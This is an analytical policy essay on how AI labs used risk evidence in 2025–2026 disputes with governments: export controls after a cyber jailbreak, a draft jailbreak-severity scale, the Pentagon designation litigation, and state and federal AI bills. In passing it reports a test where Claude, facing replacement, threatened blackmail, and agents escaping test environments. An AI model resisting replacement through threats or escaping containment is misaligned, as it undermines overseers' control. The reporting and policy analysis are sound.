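Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, became a central figure. A source told Axios that Brown had the expertise to go line by line with government specialists through how the models behave under stress. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that Amodei took a hands-off role, which reduced friction. Axios' source denied that Amodei had ever stepped aside.

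Anthropic at first wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA told it that its changes weren't good enough, according to the US official, and it then made more changes. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to restore Mythos 5 for a limited set of American organisations. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

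Mythos 5 had weaker safeguards than Fable 5, yet it came back first because only approved organisations could use it. Officials evidently trusted a list of known users more than they trusted filters.

The main technical change was a new filter. Anthropic reported that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model. The filter also refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was too pessimistic about blocking this technique, but right that a fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests the filter refuses, or how well it blocks variations on the technique.

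CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with the official's statement that CAISI had rejected some of the changes, unless CAISI thought the safeguards were strong but not strong enough for this model. CAISI's account would help clarify this, but according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, administration officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

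Anthropic also made commitments. It promised to:

- give the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers
- notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- show them its threat reports before publication
- provide computing power for government tests and research.

Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that, in Lutnick's letter, the department also reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

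The public record doesn't show whether the filter, the tests or the commitments led the government to lift the restrictions. Lutnick's public statement referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The word "now" suggests that the technical changes mattered, but Lutnick's private letter focuses more on Anthropic's future conduct. He also wrote on X that the two sides had worked to ensure "alignment" with US interests, a term too broad to show which factors mattered (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government was also under pressure from security experts and from allies who wanted access to the models.

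The new filter probably made it easier for officials to reverse their decision, since they could point to something that had changed. Even this is an inference, because nobody has published the test results from before and after the change or the standard the models had to meet.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. One source told Axios in July that a shared standard might have prevented the export controls. After the models returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 (informative) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

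Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add the scores to get a provisional level. They may raise that level if they think the formula understates the danger, for example because no one can fix the weakness soon, but they can't lower it. If the first score is zero, they stop and the jailbreak gets level 0. The table applies the four questions to Amazon's finding, using the published descriptions of it.

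| Part of the scale | What it measures | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero, if Anthropic's tests are right that weaker public models could do the same |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | Above zero, because it revealed several flaws, but Anthropic considered it narrow |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Uncertain; the wording was simple, but Moussouris described several manual steps afterwards |
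| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the technique | High once the press had described it |

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the assessors would stop at the first row and rate Amazon's finding level 0. An official who thought the bypass gave even a small capability gain would have to count the other three rows, and the last of them could add a lot to the score. In June, the scale would have narrowed the argument to whether the bypass gave any capability gain, which both sides could test, though it would not have settled the argument by itself.

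A jailbreak's capability gain depends on what other tools can already do. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

This is a sensible way to judge what one jailbreak adds, but it could mislead a government that cares about the total danger. When several labs release stronger models, each can point to the others' products and score its own jailbreaks lower, even though attackers can now do more. The company that proposed the scale also benefits from this rule in the case that led to it. That is a good reason to let someone outside the labs do the scoring, though it doesn't make the rule wrong. The draft doesn't say who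 would settle a disagreement.

### What Anthropic told the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began in autumn 2025, when the company had an agreement worth up to $200 million to supply it with AI. The Pentagon wanted a new contract that would let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the negotiations, drawing on emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

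Amodei's argument about autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. Anthropic believed, from training and testing Claude, that the model couldn't yet do this work dependably, and a mistake could have grave consequences. In January 2026 he wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of "how these particular models behave", including their failure modes, and were not meant to second-guess the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. A developer usually knows its model's weaknesses better than a customer does, so this was a natural use of technical evidence.

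Reliability mattered less in the argument about surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might malfunction by collecting more information about Americans than its user intended. But it was more concerned that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, a problem that a model that worked perfectly would make worse.

Amodei combined technical and ethical arguments in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do", and that AI could in a few cases undermine democratic values. He said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms. The company later told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

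Much of Anthropic's case on weapons, and a little of its case on surveillance, depended on how well the model worked. The court's account of the emails includes no error rate and no level of performance at which Anthropic would have dropped its objection to autonomous weapons. Without such a threshold, an official could reasonably suspect that the company would have refused regardless of the test results. Anthropic could have addressed this by proposing a joint trial and stating what result would change its mind.

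Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did not dispute the technical point. At a meeting on 24 February, he told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

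The worry about a veto had some basis. Michael stated in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. Anthropic also could not enforce the limits technically or see how the Pentagon used the model, so the limits were only promises in a contract. Still, a military has good reason to refuse a contract under which a commander might have to phone a supplier during a crisis. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued that a company embedded in military systems can't expect "a private veto over lawful operations".

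If that had been the only issue, the Pentagon could have bought AI from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

### The designation and the courts

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. His formal decision followed on 3 March. According to Herrera and Nolan, the government had never before labelled an American company a supply-chain risk.

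The decision relied on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden backdoors. He also complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Another concern was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Media reports linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company didn't object to that use. The day after Hegseth's decision, Michael told Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

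Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin sided with the company in a preliminary ruling on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law during the case, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported. In the final decisions, Anthropic again won in San Francisco and lost in Washington. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the appeals court's ruling in detail.

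| | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Result | 27 August 2026: set the designation aside | 25 September 2026: upheld the designation, 2–1 |
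| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon thought essential |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's right to due process | Did no harm, because Anthropic later had a chance to respond |

Anthropic won the argument about sabotage in Lin's court. It presented undisputed evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model after delivering it to the Pentagon, and that the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version before use. The government dropped its claim about backdoors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. That left the government's argument about what it called "trust". Lin wrote that officials could not impose such broad penalties on a company mainly for criticising their views.

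In response to the same evidence, the D.C. Circuit said that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

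The different definitions explain much of the disagreement, but the courts also reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's motive, and each had some evidence. The D.C. Circuit emphasised that Hegseth's ultimatum was about a contract term. Yet his announcement accused Anthropic of arrogance and ideology, and Lin's account better fits the ban on all business with military contractors, which went far beyond what the Pentagon needed to replace one supplier.

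The reliability argument may even have hurt Anthropic. At the hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the supplier were enough to justify the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic had told the Pentagon that Claude could fail in ways that made some uses unsafe. A judge who accepts this can conclude either that the Pentagon should limit those uses or that it should stop using Claude.

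In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law was aimed at deception and subversion, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Other labs could learn from this to say less about their models' weaknesses, at least to a customer that can punish them for it.

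On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected the government to appeal Lin's decision as well. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force unless a court changes it.

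### Why testing helped in only one dispute

Officials told Anthropic in June that they would lift the export controls once the company had addressed their security concerns. Anthropic wanted to sell Fable 5 and had nothing to lose in principle by blocking Amazon's technique. Testers could count how often the technique worked against the old filter and the new one. The two sides never publicly agreed on how dangerous the technique had been, but they no longer needed to once it had mostly stopped working.

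No test could have settled the disagreement between Anthropic and the Pentagon over whether a supplier may set conditions on lawful military use. If a trial had shown that Claude often chose the wrong target, the Pentagon could have accepted the result and still insisted that its commanders decide how to use Claude, as they do with other imperfect weapons. If Claude had passed, Anthropic would have lost its best argument about weapons but kept its main objection to surveillance.

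Tests could have narrowed the dispute, though. A joint trial might have settled whether Claude was ready for a particular autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's own evaluations were also relevant to the fear of sabotage, and Lin noted that the government's record did not explain why those evaluations would fail to detect hidden biases. But the D.C. Circuit was worried about what the company would do when it trained the next version, which can't be determined by testing the current one.

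Authority also mattered in June. On the day the export controls were imposed, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It objected to how officials had used that power and to the facts they relied on. But it never accepted that the Pentagon should have unrestricted use of its models. If Lutnick had demanded that Fable 5 do something Anthropic considered wrong, a better filter would not have ended the June dispute either.

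Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic while the Pentagon was calling it a security risk. The company briefed several agencies on its Mythos model before announcing it in April. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, began using the model that month. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

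## How do labs use risk evidence when they bargain over laws?

A lab that bargains over a bill usually asks legislators to change specific wording, so outsiders can compare its requests with its claims about risk. Sometimes a finding explains the request, because the clause would work badly if the finding is right. Often, though, the lab presents evidence for a request it would have made whatever its tests had shown.

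### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Most of its requirements applied to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Lawmakers then had to decide how to treat general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything. One proposed amendment would have counted a text or image generator as high-risk if people could mistake its output for authentic human work.

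In September 2022, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper opposing this. TIME published the paper in June 2023. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote, though it conceded that people could use the model in high-risk ways. It described its measures against misuse and argued that another part of the Act, which required companies to label AI-generated content, already dealt with the problem.

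The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. It gave their makers a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments. OpenAI may have contributed to this, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing.

The paper described safeguards without measuring how well they worked. It mainly argued that risk comes from how people use a model. That is a view about who should be legally responsible, and it doesn't depend on any test of GPT-3. OpenAI was probably right that GPT-3 was too weak to be very dangerous, but the amendment would also have covered GPT-3's successors. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now complained to TIME that OpenAI boasted about its safety work and then objected when lawmakers wanted to make that work a legal minimum.

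The final EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, added duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can comply. Companies that follow its safety chapter write a safety framework and a report on each model, covering chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Several labs' existing frameworks already covered most of these dangers and helped shape the chapter.

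Companies could choose whether to sign the code, and their public reasons had little to do with the size of the risks.

| Company | Decision in July 2025 | Main reason or reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sign | The code matched its own support for transparency and safety |
| OpenAI | Sign | It wanted simple rules, and promoted AI investment in Europe at the same time |
| Google | Sign | It worried about copyright, slow approvals and trade secrets |
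| xAI | Sign the safety chapter only | It thought the other parts would harm innovation |
| Meta | Refuse | It saw legal uncertainty and duties that went beyond the Act |

Meta made a legal argument against the code and didn't publish evidence that the code exaggerated a danger or that a required test didn't work. The argument might be correct, but an official needs a lawyer rather than a model evaluator to assess it.

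### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and guard against "critical harms", such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage.

Anthropic wrote to Wiener in July and offered to support the bill if he amended it. It argued that the science of AI safety was too young for a state agency to prescribe methods in advance. Anthropic had been running its own safety policy for less than a year and was still working out which tests were useful. It wanted the law to make companies publish plans and to hold them responsible if a catastrophe followed. The quality of a company's plan would count for or against it in court.

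Wiener accepted much of this in August.

| What Anthropic asked for | What the amended bill did |
|---|---|
| Far less power to punish a developer before any harm | Allowed fines only after harm or an imminent threat, but let the attorney general seek a court order earlier |
| A legal standard based on whether the developer took reasonable care | Replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" |
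| No new Frontier Model Division to oversee developers | Dropped the division and gave some of its work to an existing agency and a board |
| No duty on cloud companies to check who their large customers are | Kept the duty |

On 21 August Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. This was lukewarm support for a bill his company had helped to rewrite, but it was still useful to Wiener, who could tell colleagues that a frontier lab thought it could accept the rules.

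The change to enforcement is one of the better examples of technical experience affecting a clause in a bill. If good testing methods change every few months, a detailed rule will soon require the wrong tests, and legislators could understand that without seeing confidential results. But the amendments also reduced Anthropic's legal exposure, and investors and open-source developers were pressing for a weaker bill too. Figures on how often Anthropic's own tests had changed or failed would have made it easier to separate the technical reason from the commercial one, but Anthropic supplied none.

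OpenAI's letter, also dated 21 August, opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He argued that frontier models raised national security questions that Congress should handle, and that one set of federal policies would work better than a patchwork of state laws. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". He pointed out that leaving California wouldn't exempt a company from the bill, which covered anyone doing business in the state.

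Kwon had a reasonable point about national security, because a state can't arrange classified tests of a model's knowledge of weapons. But his letter didn't use OpenAI's evaluations to show that a required safeguard would fail or that a threshold was wrong. He discussed risk to support his demand that the federal government, rather than the state, should regulate, and Wiener could not have met that demand by editing the bill.

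Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller models turned out to be just as dangerous. None of the August amendments addressed this objection. He also asked for rules based on empirical evidence about what AI systems could do.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom turned to a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. Their June 2025 report cited disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that the companies' newest models were getting closer to helping novices make biological weapons. It recommended that companies publish more about safety, report incidents and accept outside checks. Wiener drew on the report for SB 53, which Newsom signed that September.

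Evidence from the labs influenced the law partly through system cards, which independent academics read and weighed against other sources. Their review probably made the findings more credible than a lobbyist could have. The labs had published the cards to explain their own safeguards, not to support a position on a bill.

SB 53's main duties also resemble things that some labs already did.

| Duty in SB 53 | Earlier practice | What the law added |
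|---|---|---|
| Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk | Anthropic and OpenAI published such plans in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024 | Large developers must have a plan and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | System cards | A company can't release the model first and publish months later |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Occasional public reports on incidents and misuse | A legal definition and deadlines |

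Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it, arguing that it would formalise what responsible labs were already doing. Existing practice gave legislators good evidence that the duties were feasible, and companies that had already published safety plans could hardly call them an impossible burden. The law also stopped labs from quietly abandoning the practice when a rival released a new model, which was a concern after Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring.

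A law modelled on existing practice also copies its weaknesses. Under SB 53, each developer still writes its own plan and chooses its own danger thresholds. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, something labs did not yet do routinely, and legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes two new California laws from 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess frontier models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029.

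In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked California to treat a lab as compliant if it had signed the EU code or had a testing agreement with the federal government. Legislators accepted a small part of the idea, letting the state recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. The full proposal would have given OpenAI a legal benefit for showing its evidence to CAISI under a voluntary agreement.

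New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original bill, by Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark of Anthropic criticised the fines because he thought they could hit smaller companies for technical violations. However, the bill covered only developers that spent very large sums on training.

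Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The changes removed the ban on unsafe releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. But developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result. No lab had published evidence that a release ban would fail to prevent harm. Consistency with California and the cost of the penalties explain the changes better than any finding about models.

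### The fight over state laws

Federal preemption means an act of Congress overrides state laws on the same subject. Labs that want it argue that fifty sets of rules would waste effort and confuse developers. Opponents reply that Congress might replace the state rules with little or nothing.

In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI proposed that labs that voluntarily worked with the federal government on testing get relief from state rules. It was offering access to risk evidence in exchange for federal preemption of those rules, and its request didn't depend on what the tests would find. OpenAI also stressed competition with China. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* notes that Amazon complained about a patchwork of state rules without explicitly requesting preemption, while Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention the subject.

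That spring the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic irritated White House officials by lobbying members of Congress against it. Amodei made the case in The New York Times in June. He described an Anthropic test in which Claude, facing replacement, threatened to reveal a user's affair, and he also cited worrying results from OpenAI and Google models. He argued that ten years was far too long for a technology changing this fast, and proposed a federal transparency law instead.

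The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The Markup (2025) reported that the Republicans who led the revolt said they were worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. Amodei's examples supported his argument well, because it is unwise to freeze regulation of an unpredictable technology for ten years. But there is little reason to think the blackmail test decided the vote, since a senator worried only about deepfakes would have voted the same way.

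Preemption's supporters tried again in November, this time through the annual defence bill. President Trump was now pushing hard for it, but the bill needed 60 Senate votes rather than 50, and the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee was opposed, according to Transformer's *Preemption isn’t looking any better second time round*. *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, a later Transformer article, blamed the attempt's failure on the decision to seek preemption without a meaningful federal standard, which united child-safety groups, Steve Bannon's wing of the Republican party, AI safety advocates and the left against it. In December Trump issued an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to WLF (2026), a legal foundation's commentary. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the question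 went back to Congress.

Supporters of preemption then began to offer more in return. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would set federal rules for model safety and override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall as written. He attributed the change in Washington's attitude to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos that April, after which Trump officials stopped dismissing the security risks.

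Mythos is the clearest case of a lab's evidence changing what a federal negotiation was about. Before April, the administration mainly wanted to remove state rules. Afterwards, serious proposals also had to include a federal plan for dangerous models. The evidence did not settle what should happen to state laws, because someone alarmed by Mythos could want one strong national regulator or want every state to keep its powers until that regulator existed.

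Anthropic took roughly the latter position. On 10 June it told Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Meanwhile, Illinois passed its own frontier AI bill, SB 315. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argued that the long effort to prevent federal rules had encouraged states to write their own.

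### The Senate talks of 2026

The most promising federal bill in the autumn of 2026 came from Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Interest rose in September after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that labs and advocacy groups were already giving comments on the unpublished text to congressional staff.

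According to Reuters, whose reporting appears in Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would have:

- required developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks
- let the government block the release of some unsafe models, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court
- overridden state AI laws.

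The senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any deal had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Cruz later spoke of "independent judges".

OpenAI supported the talks more strongly than any other lab. Chris Lehane wrote on 9 September that OpenAI's own models and research showed "a new chapter in AI capabilities", and that Congress should prefer meaningful action to "policy perfection". The company emailed congressional offices the same day. LaCasse reports that its strategy included mandatory national safety requirements, support for some state legislation, industry-led standards, and global standards even if they slowed progress. OpenAI had previously opposed SB 1047, and newer evidence about its models is a plausible reason for the change. That evidence supported acting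 soon, but it didn't show why this draft was better than a stricter one.

Anthropic, many Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself (Gold and Wu, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, 2026). If a lab chooses the tests, runs them and interprets the results, it may be able to meet a duty to prevent catastrophe with little more than a document saying that it has done so. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was outside the talks and posted her objections on X (Semafor, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026).

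By 29 September the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the November election and January. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* reports that Punchbowl's sources also blamed disagreements with Anthropic. The company wanted labs to disclose their systems' risks publicly, and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek orders against models.

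### Anthropic's own bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft made the company's position on enforcement much clearer, and many of Anthropic's usual allies disliked it. They compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had based on their June draft and introduced in July.

| | Senate draft, as reported in September | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
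|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models | Undecided | Outside evaluators, with standards and licences | Outside evaluators who certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | The government decides, and a company can go to court | Easier than under Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department must first persuade a federal court |
| State laws | Overrides state AI laws | Overrides frontier AI laws such as SB 53 | Does the same, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

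Under Anthropic's draft, a court could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The harm had to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) notes that these thresholds mirror California's laws. In SB 53, however, the same numbers describe the disasters that a company must plan for, while Anthropic was using them to limit when a government could intervene.

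Test results before a release are often inconclusive. For Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic could say only that it couldn't rule out a danger. A court that must find an imminent risk would probably not act on such results. The judge would also have to weigh the harm that an order would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

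Some clauses do seem to follow from recent evidence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, praised the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and AI systems that do AI research, and thought them better than FRONTIER's. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments that summer. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, reports that Cantwell's framework of 7 October also lists agents "escaping secure testing environments" among the risks that federal standards should address. A lab and a senator would probably not both have given this problem so much attention without the incidents.

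The court requirement stems from the export controls of June, which gave Anthropic good reason to want a judge involved. But that episode doesn't show that a dangerous model's risks will be easy to prove in court. A bill could meet Anthropic's concern by letting the government suspend a model for a few weeks and requiring a quick hearing afterwards.

The evaluator clause is harder to defend. Anthropic had worried in September about an industry that polices itself, yet its draft let evaluators register without meeting any standard and let labs pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft required evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but a weak evaluator might never find one.

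An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft's language on preemption was not precise enough and that Anthropic would revise it.

### Where federal law stood in December

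Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, by margins that surprised almost everyone. Hashim thought that strong AI legislation had become much more likely (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026). The three senators' bill does not appear to have reached a committee vote by early December, and any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

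Cantwell is now in line to lead the Commerce Committee. Her framework would have NIST set standards for frontier models, with continuous testing by the government and outside groups, independent audits and mandatory incident reports. It has no legislative text yet, and an aide said penalties were still open for discussion. Members of both parties also formed a caucus in November to work on AI safety legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*).

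House Democrats have discussed a select committee on AI with subpoena power, according to LaCasse. That could change the bargaining more than another hearing would, because the committee could demand test records instead of depending on the results a lab chooses to include with its request.

### Election money

While labs sent comments on draft bills, people connected to them funded election campaigns. Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates.

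Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, aimed to discourage AI regulation and started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026). Its main rival, Public First, supports regulation, and Anthropic gave $20 million to the group behind it in February 2026. Meta funded its own super PACs in Texas and California and joined Google in backing another, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

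The published totals cover different things and often include the same dollars, so nobody should add them together.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $250 million | Spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs combined, over the whole election |
| Over $180 million | Donations by AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms |
| $50.7 million | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First in the primaries |
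| $21.3 million | The part of that primary spending that went on one candidate, Alex Bores |
| $7.4 million | Leading the Future's spending on general election races up to 26 October |

The first figure comes from White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). The last three come from The Intercept, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in New York. The two networks spent 42% of their primary money supporting or opposing him, and he lost in June. Other legislators could easily have taken this as a warning about writing AI bills, but one of the advertisements against him was about his former employer Palantir's work for the immigration agency, not safety plans or incident reports. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

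Leading the Future became more cautious after the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties, and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina, lost, as did most of the Republicans they backed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). White also concluded that most of the crypto and AI money in competitive races went to losers. These results don't prove that voters were punishing the industry, because Republicans lost nearly everywhere and fewer than 0.5% of respondents in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centres as their most important issue (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*).

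The money mainly made it politically riskier for legislators to disagree with the donors. Even this had limited effect. Congress refused to pass preemption in late 2025, although everyone knew that Leading the Future had over $100 million and wanted it passed. Labs also kept making technical arguments to Congress, commenting on draft clauses throughout the campaign. The money did little to support those arguments, since legislators can't learn how to test a model from an advertisement about immigration.

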